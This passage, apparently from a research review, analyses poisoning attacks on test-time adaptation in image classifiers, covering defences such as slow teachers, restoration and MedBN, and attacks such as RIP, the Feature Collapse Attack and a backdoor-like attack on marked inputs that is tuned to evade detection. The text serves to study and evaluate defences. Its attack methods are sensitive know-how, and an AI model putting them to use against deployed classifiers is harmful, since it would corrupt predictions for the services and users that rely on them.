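A model can reach an error of about 20% without learning anything. In the original CoTTA experiments, which used the same kind of network and had no attacker, batch statistics with no gradient steps gave an error of 20.4%. An error of about 20% therefore doesn't show that the defences almost completely succeeded, even though it is close to Tent's 19.72% with no attacker.

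Poison in separate batches can't affect such a model. The study's formal definition puts poisoned and benign inputs into one batch, but its appendix describes poisoned batches placed between benign ones. An operator facing these attacks on CIFAR10-C could therefore have switched off the gradient steps and expected about the same error as with all four defences, with less computation.

The combined defences may have blocked the poison while letting the model learn from benign inputs, or they may have blocked nearly all learning. Error under attack is not enough to tell which happened, because Tent's gradient steps make so little difference on this test set even without an attack. It would help to measure each combination's error without an attack, and to use a test set on which gradient steps make a larger difference.

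### Restoring the student behind a slow teacher

Simple arithmetic suggests that restoration and a slow teacher should work well together. Suppose a burst of poison shifts the student's weights by a distance $D$, and afterwards only restoration moves them. When the teacher takes its share at batch $i$, the student's average displacement is $(1-p)^{i-1}D$. The teacher adds a fraction $1-\beta$ of that to what it has kept from earlier batches, so after $n$ batches its displacement is

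$$e'_n = (1-\beta)\,D\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}(1-p)^{i-1} = (1-\beta)\,D\;\frac{\beta^n-(1-p)^n}{\beta-(1-p)}$$

With $\beta = 0.999$ and $p = 0.01$, this becomes $\frac{D}{9}\left(0.999^n - 0.99^n\right)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^n = \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.999} \approx 10.05$$

which holds at about 255 batches. The teacher's displacement then peaks at roughly 8% of $D$. The table compares this with a teacher whose student stays displaced because nothing restores it.

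| Batches after the burst | Student, with restoration | Teacher, with restoration | Teacher, without restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% of $D$ | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 69 | 50% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| 255 | 7.7% | 7.8% | 23% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 4.1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0.6% | 95% |

The teacher's displacement peaks when the student's has fallen to the same level. After that, the student is less displaced than the teacher, so averaging in its weights reduces the teacher's displacement.

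The teacher helps much less if the poisoning never stops, because it only delays the damage. Under a constant push of $d$ per batch, restoration limits the student's displacement to about $100d$, and the teacher eventually reaches the same displacement.

These calculations omit how bad labels push the weights further. Even so, they make it surprising that restoration added nothing to the other three defences. Su and colleagues report this result without explaining it, so what follows is inference.

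The most likely reason restoration barely changed the error is that the filter and the altered copies had already kept $D$ small. If poison hardly moves the student, reducing the part that reaches the teacher to 8% makes little difference. The error was already close to Tent's unattacked level before restoration was added, which fits this explanation. Restoration also undoes useful changes, which could explain the slight increase in error, if that increase is real.

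The benefit of restoration also depends on how many weights are trained. In CoTTA's original tests, which had no attacker, restoration lowered the error on CIFAR10-C from 17.4% to 16.2%. CoTTA trains every weight, while the entropy minimisation in the ablation presumably trained only Tent's scales and shifts. A model with more weights to train can drift further, which gives restoration more to correct.

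Restoration may also have acted on the wrong copy, because it cleans the student while the teacher supplies the answers. Liu and colleagues restored the teacher instead. Under the same assumptions as before, with the student displaced for good, the teacher's displacement would settle where

$$e' = 0.99\,(0.999\,e' + 0.001\,D)$$

which is about 9% of $D$. The teacher would stay fairly clean even if the student never recovered. Liu and colleagues had no attacker in their tests, though, so this arrangement is untested as a defence against poison.

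Running the teacher and restoration together, without the filter or the altered copies, would test whether the pair works as the arithmetic suggests. Repeating the sequence of corruptions several times would give damage that builds slowly time to appear.

### CoTTA and ROID under attack

Su and colleagues also attacked complete methods that contain several of these defences. CoTTA has all of them except the entropy filter. ROID averages its weights with the source weights, favours confident predictions and has its own consistency loss on altered copies. The table shows their benign error in per cent when half of the stream is poisoned and the poison is evenly spaced.

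| Test set and method | No attack | Low-entropy poison | High-entropy poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, CoTTA | 16.46 | 18.12 | 17.54 |
| CIFAR10-C, ROID | 16.37 | 19.06 | 17.00 |
| CIFAR100-C, CoTTA | 32.13 | 32.81 | 32.50 |
| CIFAR100-C, ROID | 29.11 | 32.27 | 31.48 |

On CIFAR10-C, neither attack raises the error of CoTTA or ROID by more than 2.7 points, whereas the same attacks add 34 and 54 points to Tent's. Both methods stay below the 20.4% error of batch statistics alone, so they still learn something useful. Without an attack, CoTTA's gradient steps lower its error by about four points, and it keeps more than half of that gain under either kind of poison. ROID's gain without an attack is similar, and it keeps most of it under high-entropy poison but only about a third under low-entropy poison.

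CoTTA does better than the four defences in the ablation without using a filter. This is probably partly because it trains every weight on the teacher's labels and starts from a lower error. But training more weights doesn't by itself make a model resistant. TTAC trains the whole feature extractor to match stored statistics from the source data, and its error still rose from 17.41% to 34.00% under low-entropy poison.

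Su and colleagues link the resistance of CoTTA and ROID to their use of a moving average. CoTTA's average follows the student and gradually forgets the source model, whereas ROID's moves the adapted weights 1% of the way back to $\theta_0$ at every step, which has the same average effect as restoration with $p = 0.01$. ROID's result is therefore better evidence for returning to the source model than for slow teachers. It also suggests that the ablation shouldn't rule out restoration, although ROID's other safeguards may explain much of its resistance.

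Timing matters more for CoTTA than it did for Tent. When Su and colleagues concentrated the high-entropy poison in a short period, CoTTA's error on CIFAR10-C reached 20.86%, compared with 16.18% on the matching stream without an attack. Evenly spaced poison had added only about one percentage point. This difference is consistent with CoTTA's use of a slow teacher, which resists brief disturbances better than sustained ones. At 20.86% error, CoTTA no longer outperforms batch statistics alone.

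Some of the low figures may reflect the limits of the attack. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't guarantee a large effect on every method, especially those that combine several defences.

### When the simplest attack did the most harm

On ImageNet-C, the simplest attack did the most harm to CoTTA and ROID. The attacker sends standard adversarial examples prepared on the source model, without trying to follow the model as it adapts or to match the features of benign images. The table gives benign error in per cent under this attack and on the matching stream without an attack.

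| Method | Evenly spaced: no attack | Evenly spaced: attack | Concentrated: no attack | Concentrated: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 63.49 | 62.64 | 61.81 | 62.09 |
| SAR | 61.26 | 61.66 | 59.52 | 65.58 |
| CoTTA | 63.02 | 68.83 | 62.51 | 72.39 |
| ROID | 53.42 | 59.89 | 50.36 | 59.76 |

The attack barely changes Tent's error, but raises CoTTA's by about 6 points when the poison is evenly spaced and by about 10 when it is concentrated. Tent, which has no defences, ends up more accurate than CoTTA. *MedBN* measured an error of 66.62% for batch statistics alone on this test set, so CoTTA's gradient steps probably increase its error overall when it is under attack.

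These results conflict with the same study's general claim that attacks without feature matching pose little risk to the more advanced methods. The claim holds for CoTTA on the two CIFAR sets but not on ImageNet-C.

CoTTA still does better than Tent if the attacker can choose the poison. Evenly spaced high-entropy poison raised Tent's error on ImageNet-C to 78.03% and CoTTA's to 63.84% in the main results (an appendix table gives 66.40% for CoTTA). Each method's highest error across all the evenly spaced attacks was 78.03% for Tent, 72.58% for SAR, 68.83% for CoTTA and 59.89% for ROID. All four are below the source model's 82.08%, so adapting under these attacks was still better than running the source model unchanged.

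Differences in the loss functions may explain why this attack harms the better-defended methods more. It tends to produce confident mistakes, and Tent's gradient nearly vanishes when the model is confident. ROID's loss was designed to rely less on uncertain predictions, and it keeps pushing until confidence reaches 99%. With two classes, where $p$ is the probability of the leading class and $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the sizes of the push on its score are

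$$\text{Tent: } p(1-p)\,z \qquad\qquad \text{ROID: } (2p-1) + 2p(1-p)\,z$$

before ROID's extra weighting. At a confidence just below 99%, Tent's push is about 0.05 and ROID's about 1.07, more than 20 times as large. CoTTA's push depends on the gap between student and teacher, so a confident mistake can still change its weights whenever the two disagree, and it trains all of them.

Nobody has tested this explanation, and it is incomplete. The same attack, evenly spaced, raised CoTTA's error on CIFAR10-C only from 16.46% to 16.88%, and nothing in the loss functions explains why the attack does so much more damage on ImageNet-C.

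## Attackers who know the defences

A defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against an attacker who studies it and looks for inputs it handles badly. Su and colleagues designed their low-entropy poison to pass entropy filters, and Koziak and Guo broke SAFER with an attack that accounted for its random alterations.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an *adaptive attack* as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using any knowledge of the defence that the threat model allows. The term is unrelated to test-time adaptation. One defence in the study resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had tested it with an attack tuned to a small, fixed set of resizings, and the model still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. An attack that accounted for the full range of resizings reduced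 this to zero. The study broke seven of the nine defences it examined.

A defence may stop a weak attack and still fall to a slightly modified one, according to *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences even though the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13, so they concluded that an evaluator has to tune the attack to each defence by hand.

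### Harm that an average hides

An attacker can also pursue an aim that the test didn't measure. Most of the results for weight-protecting defences are benign error, averaged over all users. Suppose 1% of benign inputs are the attacker's real victims. The model normally misclassifies 20% of them, and the attack raises that to 90%. If nothing else changes, average error rises by

$$0.01 \times (90 - 20) = 0.7 \text{ points}$$

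which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. An operator without labels can't measure even that.

Nguyen and Nguyen designed their attack of May 2026 to exploit this. The attacker chooses a target label and a mark, such as a small patch in each corner of an image or a faint wave pattern across it. The attacker wants the model to give that label to every input with the mark and to treat all other inputs normally. The attacker never sees the victims' inputs. The mark gets into those inputs some other way, for example on an object that a victim's camera photographs. The effect resembles a backdoor, a hidden fault that attackers usually plant by tampering with training, but here the source model is clean.

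The attacker is grey-box and shares batches of 200 images with the victims. In each batch, 5% of the inputs are victims and half come from the attacker. The attacker can change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The table gives targeted success rates on CIFAR10-C in per cent, averaged over all five levels of severity. (DeYO is another method based on entropy.)

| Method | Wave pattern | Corner patches | Wave pattern, with MedBN | Corner patches, with MedBN |
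|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 89.59 | 79.28 | 78.03 | 71.85 |
| RPL | 93.17 | 86.78 | 76.92 | 81.29 |
| EATA | 90.21 | 80.34 | 79.15 | 73.82 |
| SAR | 95.90 | 93.33 | 84.44 | 83.06 |
| DeYO | 91.15 | 82.48 | 79.14 | 73.93 |

Without an attack, marked inputs received the target label about 3% of the time.

Nguyen and Nguyen argue that EATA and SAR failed because the poison had even lower entropy than benign inputs, so the filters let it through. But their attack also works through the batch statistics, which the poison shifts before any filter can act. This could explain why SAR and RPL, which both learn slowly, were the easiest to attack. The attacker prepares the poison on the source model, and a model that has changed little still closely matches it.

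MedBN reduced the success rate only to about 80%, although in its own tests the median had cut targeted success on CIFAR10-C from 84% to 19%. Part of the difference is probably because the attacker here controlled half the batch, and the median's guarantee fails once that happens.

Another reason, according to Nguyen and Nguyen, is that attackers usually improve their poison by following gradients, and the gradient of a median is zero for every value except the middle one. This makes good poison harder to find but doesn't make the model much safer, since poison prepared on a model with ordinary normalisation still worked on one with medians. The earlier figure of 19% may therefore partly reflect how hard good poison was to find.

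The attack succeeded much less often against CoTTA, about 13% of the time, though a simple change to the poisoned inputs raised this to about 41%. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the 13% figure to the slow teacher, and say the changed inputs push the weights in a more consistent direction, so averaging no longer cancels their effect. This explanation seems incomplete, because the attack acts within a single batch, and a teacher with the usual averaging factor takes in only 0.1% of the student's change in that time. CoTTA's averaging over altered copies may explain more of its resistance, but they didn't test its parts separately.

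### How well the attack hides

Nguyen and Nguyen compared predictions on unmarked inputs with and without the attack to judge whether an operator would notice it. The share of inputs that received each label hardly changed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for an earlier attack they had adapted to the same aim. But mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, so some predictions may have become wrong even though the shares stayed stable.

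Other signals changed more. One score measured the shift in the entropies of unmarked inputs, and another measured the change in how often the model gave different predictions for an image and its altered copy. The final attack scored 0.225 and 20.19, almost the same as the 0.245 and 20.12 for a version not designed to avoid detection. An operator who regularly compared predictions for images and their altered copies might well notice something wrong.

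The success rate also depends on how the attacker's share varies from batch to batch. It averaged about 60% when shares were spread evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when most were near 10%. With a larger network, ResNet-50, the wave pattern's success rate fell to between 41% and 76% on CIFAR10-C but was above 95% on ImageNet-C. A defence that tries to remove suspicious marks from images reduced the corner patches' success rate to between 51% and 66%.

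The experiment also tested two earlier attacks, both in their original form and redirected at marked inputs. Against EATA, the attack by Su and colleagues succeeded 7.5% of the time in its original form and 22.8% when redirected. The Feature Collapse Attack's success rate rose from 6.8% to 52.0%. Testing only the original versions would have made EATA look almost immune to attacks on marked inputs.

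### The Feature Collapse Attack

Wu and colleagues' attack on a whole batch uses the correct labels of the benign inputs. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* argues that even a malicious insider wouldn't have those labels. The attack raised Tent's error on CIFAR10-C by only one point when it used the model's own predictions instead.

The Feature Collapse Attack, introduced in the same paper at ICLR 2025, needs no labels. A well-trained network tends to gather each class's features into a tight cluster, and the attack is designed to break up those clusters for benign inputs. In the main tests, the attacker knows the current weights and can see the whole batch of 200 images. The attacker poisons 40 of them, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives benign error on CIFAR10-C in per cent.

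| Method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, with labels | Feature Collapse Attack | Feature Collapse Attack, source weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics alone | 19.98 | 34.11 | 38.87 | 36.03 |
| Tent | 19.72 | 33.62 | 37.95 | 35.98 |
| EATA | 23.05 | 36.80 | 40.15 | 37.41 |
| SAR | 19.70 | 33.50 | 37.33 | 34.83 |
| SoTTA | 20.27 | 34.39 | 38.37 | 36.29 |

The attack raises the error by 17 to 19 points in every row, so the filters and the search for flat minima make almost no difference. It does as much damage to a model that takes no gradient steps, which suggests it works mainly through the batch statistics. Hiding the current weights from the attacker lowers the error by only two or three points.

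Poisoning a smaller share of the batch still raises Tent's error. It was 24.81% with 5% of the batch poisoned, about five points above normal, and 29.98% with 10%.

*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* concludes that existing defences hardly work against this attack. The poisoned inputs resembled benign ones in entropy and gradient size, and many had low values of both. MedBN was also largely ineffective, even though the attacker supplied only a fifth of the batch. The attacker's share therefore can't fully explain MedBN's poor results against marked inputs. Weighting the stored source statistics at 80% lowered Tent's error under attack from 37.95% to 33.56%.

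This conclusion doesn't extend to slow teachers or random restoration, because none of the five methods uses either. The paper's appendix reports that starting from an adversarially trained source model did work as a defence. An attack then raised Tent's error on CIFAR10-C only from 16.22% to 18.01%. On CIFAR100-C the error rose by about one point, but the adversarially trained model already had an error of 41.59% without an attack, compared with 30.91% for a standard model.

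### Reusing the model's mistakes

In RIP ("reusing of incorrect predictions"), a black-box attack that Hoang and colleagues published in December 2024, the attacker picks a class and repeatedly submits images of it that the model has already misclassified. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights and doesn't alter the images, so a detector of adversarial changes would miss the attack, although a check for repeated images might catch it.

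To explain the effect, Hoang and colleagues extended their earlier model of two groups of points on a line. In their simulation, the true centres are −1 and 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. If the model assigns each point to the nearer centre, the boundary starts at 0.5, and about 6.7% of the upper group falls on the wrong side.

Suppose the model now receives only those misplaced points. It treats them as members of the lower group and moves that group's centre towards them. The boundary moves up as well, which creates new mistakes. Write $t$ for the distance from the boundary to the upper centre, which stays at 2. On average, the misplaced points lie $\phi(t)/\Phi(-t)$ below that centre, where $\phi(t)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$ and $\Phi(-t)$ is the share of the curve beyond it. The boundary is halfway between the two centres, so it stops moving when

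$$t = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(-t)}$$

which holds at about 0.61. By then the boundary has moved to 1.39, and the model misplaces 27% of the upper group. The damage is serious but limited.

In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, repeated mistakes alone also shifted the boundary but didn't cause a complete collapse. The model collapsed only when it also trained on altered copies, which they simulated by adding random noise to each point. They argue that the copies of a mistake spread out around it, and the model extends the wrong class to cover them all. A slower moving average reduced the effect.

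They then tested seven real methods, sending each 500 batches of 64 images with impulse noise, and repeated every test with ten different victim classes. The table shows error in per cent, averaged over all classes and the whole run. TRIBE is a self-training method that uses three networks.

| Method | CIFAR10-C, no attack | CIFAR10-C, RIP | CIFAR100-C, no attack | CIFAR100-C, RIP | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, RIP |
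|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 72.92 | 72.92 | 39.37 | 39.37 | 81.55 | 81.55 |
| CoTTA | 31.05 | 34.17 | 42.62 | 43.83 | 75.24 | 75.93 |
| EATA | 29.52 | 34.88 | 29.26 | 42.51 | 75.68 | 75.71 |
| Robust Mean Teacher | 28.71 | 35.02 | 33.71 | 41.55 | 71.82 | 74.96 |
| ROID | 28.36 | 37.19 | 28.85 | 47.29 | 70.61 | 75.36 |
| PeTTA | 33.85 | 47.04 | 36.34 | 46.17 | 74.39 | 81.74 |
| RoTTA | 44.92 | 58.72 | 37.51 | 53.54 | 81.05 | 82.37 |
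| TRIBE | 45.37 | 55.02 | 36.08 | 56.91 | 77.37 | 79.78 |

Under RIP, CoTTA's error rises least on both CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C. ROID loses about 9 points of accuracy on CIFAR10-C and 18 on CIFAR100-C, although it had resisted the attacks of Su and colleagues about as well as CoTTA on CIFAR10-C. Every method does worse than the source model on CIFAR100-C under RIP, but CoTTA already did so without an attack.

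On ImageNet-C, averaging the error over 1,000 classes can hide the loss of one. EATA's error rose by just 0.03 points. If the model had stopped recognising a class of average difficulty altogether, the error would have risen by only about 0.024 points. We therefore can't tell from the average whether EATA lost the victim class completely or was barely affected.

To find the cause, Hoang and colleagues varied one component at a time in a simple method similar to CoTTA. Losses that used altered copies were more vulnerable, and stronger alterations increased the damage. Pseudo-labels from the teacher were safer than those from the student, and a slower teacher was safer still, but neither stopped the attack. Mixing in the source weights also reduced the risk but did not remove it.

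Adding altered copies greatly reduced error under low-entropy poison in tests by Su and colleagues, but it could make the model easier to attack with RIP. CoTTA uses altered copies and still resists RIP fairly well, probably because its teacher supplies the labels.

### What these attacks take for granted

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Attacker's share in the main tests | Must share a batch with victims |
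|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on marked inputs | Source weights | Half of each batch | Yes |
| Feature Collapse Attack | Current weights and the rest of the batch | 20% of each batch | Yes |
| RIP | The model's answers | The whole stream for 500 batches | No |

An operator could reasonably object to each of these conditions. Many services never publish their source weights. Processing each customer's inputs in separate batches would block attacks that depend on shared statistics. Few outsiders could supply half of a busy stream, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that RIP has to occupy the stream for a long time.

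But no single objection applies to all three attacks. RIP never uses the model's weights, so keeping them secret doesn't stop it. Putting customers' data in separate batches doesn't stop it either if all customers still share one adapting model. Source weights are also often public, because many developers start from a model that anyone can download.

CoTTA's results are the best evidence that defences can work. It lost the least accuracy to RIP on the CIFAR sets. Even after the change to the poisoned inputs, the targeted attack succeeded less than half as often against CoTTA as it did on average against the other five methods. Still, a 41% success rate is a serious threat to anyone whose inputs carry the mark, and Nguyen and Nguyen didn't optimise the attack against CoTTA. An attacker who did might succeed more often. CoTTA can also collapse on long streams even without an attacker.

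### What a fair test would include

A fair test would start with a claim precise enough to prove wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends stating the accuracy, the limit on changes to the input and what the attacker knows. For an adapting model, the claim must also state the attacker's share of the data, the length of the stream and whether attacker and victims share batches. For example, a testable claim would be that benign error stays below 25% over a million images when a grey-box attacker supplies 5% of every batch.

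Evaluations should assume that the attacker knows the defence and its settings. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also advises against limiting the attacker's computing power, since a defence that only makes attacks slower to prepare isn't more robust. Queries to the live model, however, should count towards the attack budget, as they do in Su and colleagues' protocol.

Evaluators should run several attacks and report the worst result for each defence. On CIFAR10-C, the two attacks that Su and colleagues designed did the most harm on average across seven methods, but an older attack, Adversarial Poisoning, did slightly more harm against CoTTA, with an error of 18.34% compared with 18.12% for low-entropy poison. The MedBN results are a reason to also include attacks prepared without the defence, in case the defence only makes the attacker's search harder.

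Each adapted attack also needs testing on an undefended model, because hiding from a defence can weaken the attack. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for poisoned training data, does this. Some adapted attacks became so weak that they succeeded less than 10% of the time even without the filter. For another attack, the filter caught all of the original poison but only 12.67% of the adapted version, and the attack's success rate without the filter rose from 26.46% to 33.88%.

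An outside attacker is most likely to control only a small share of the inputs, so a test should include shares of 1% and 5% as well as 20% and 50%. It should report results for mixed and unmixed batches separately.

The stream has to be long enough for slow damage to appear. Each attacked run also needs an unattacked run of the same length for comparison, because the model might have collapsed without the attack. In some runs, the evaluator should stop the attack partway through and measure how long the model takes to recover, since restoration and resets are meant to help most at that point.

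The test should report average benign error alongside the targeted success rate, the error on the worst-affected class and the number of victims. If victims make up 5% of a 200-image batch, each batch has only ten, so the success rate from a single batch can change only in steps of ten percentage points.
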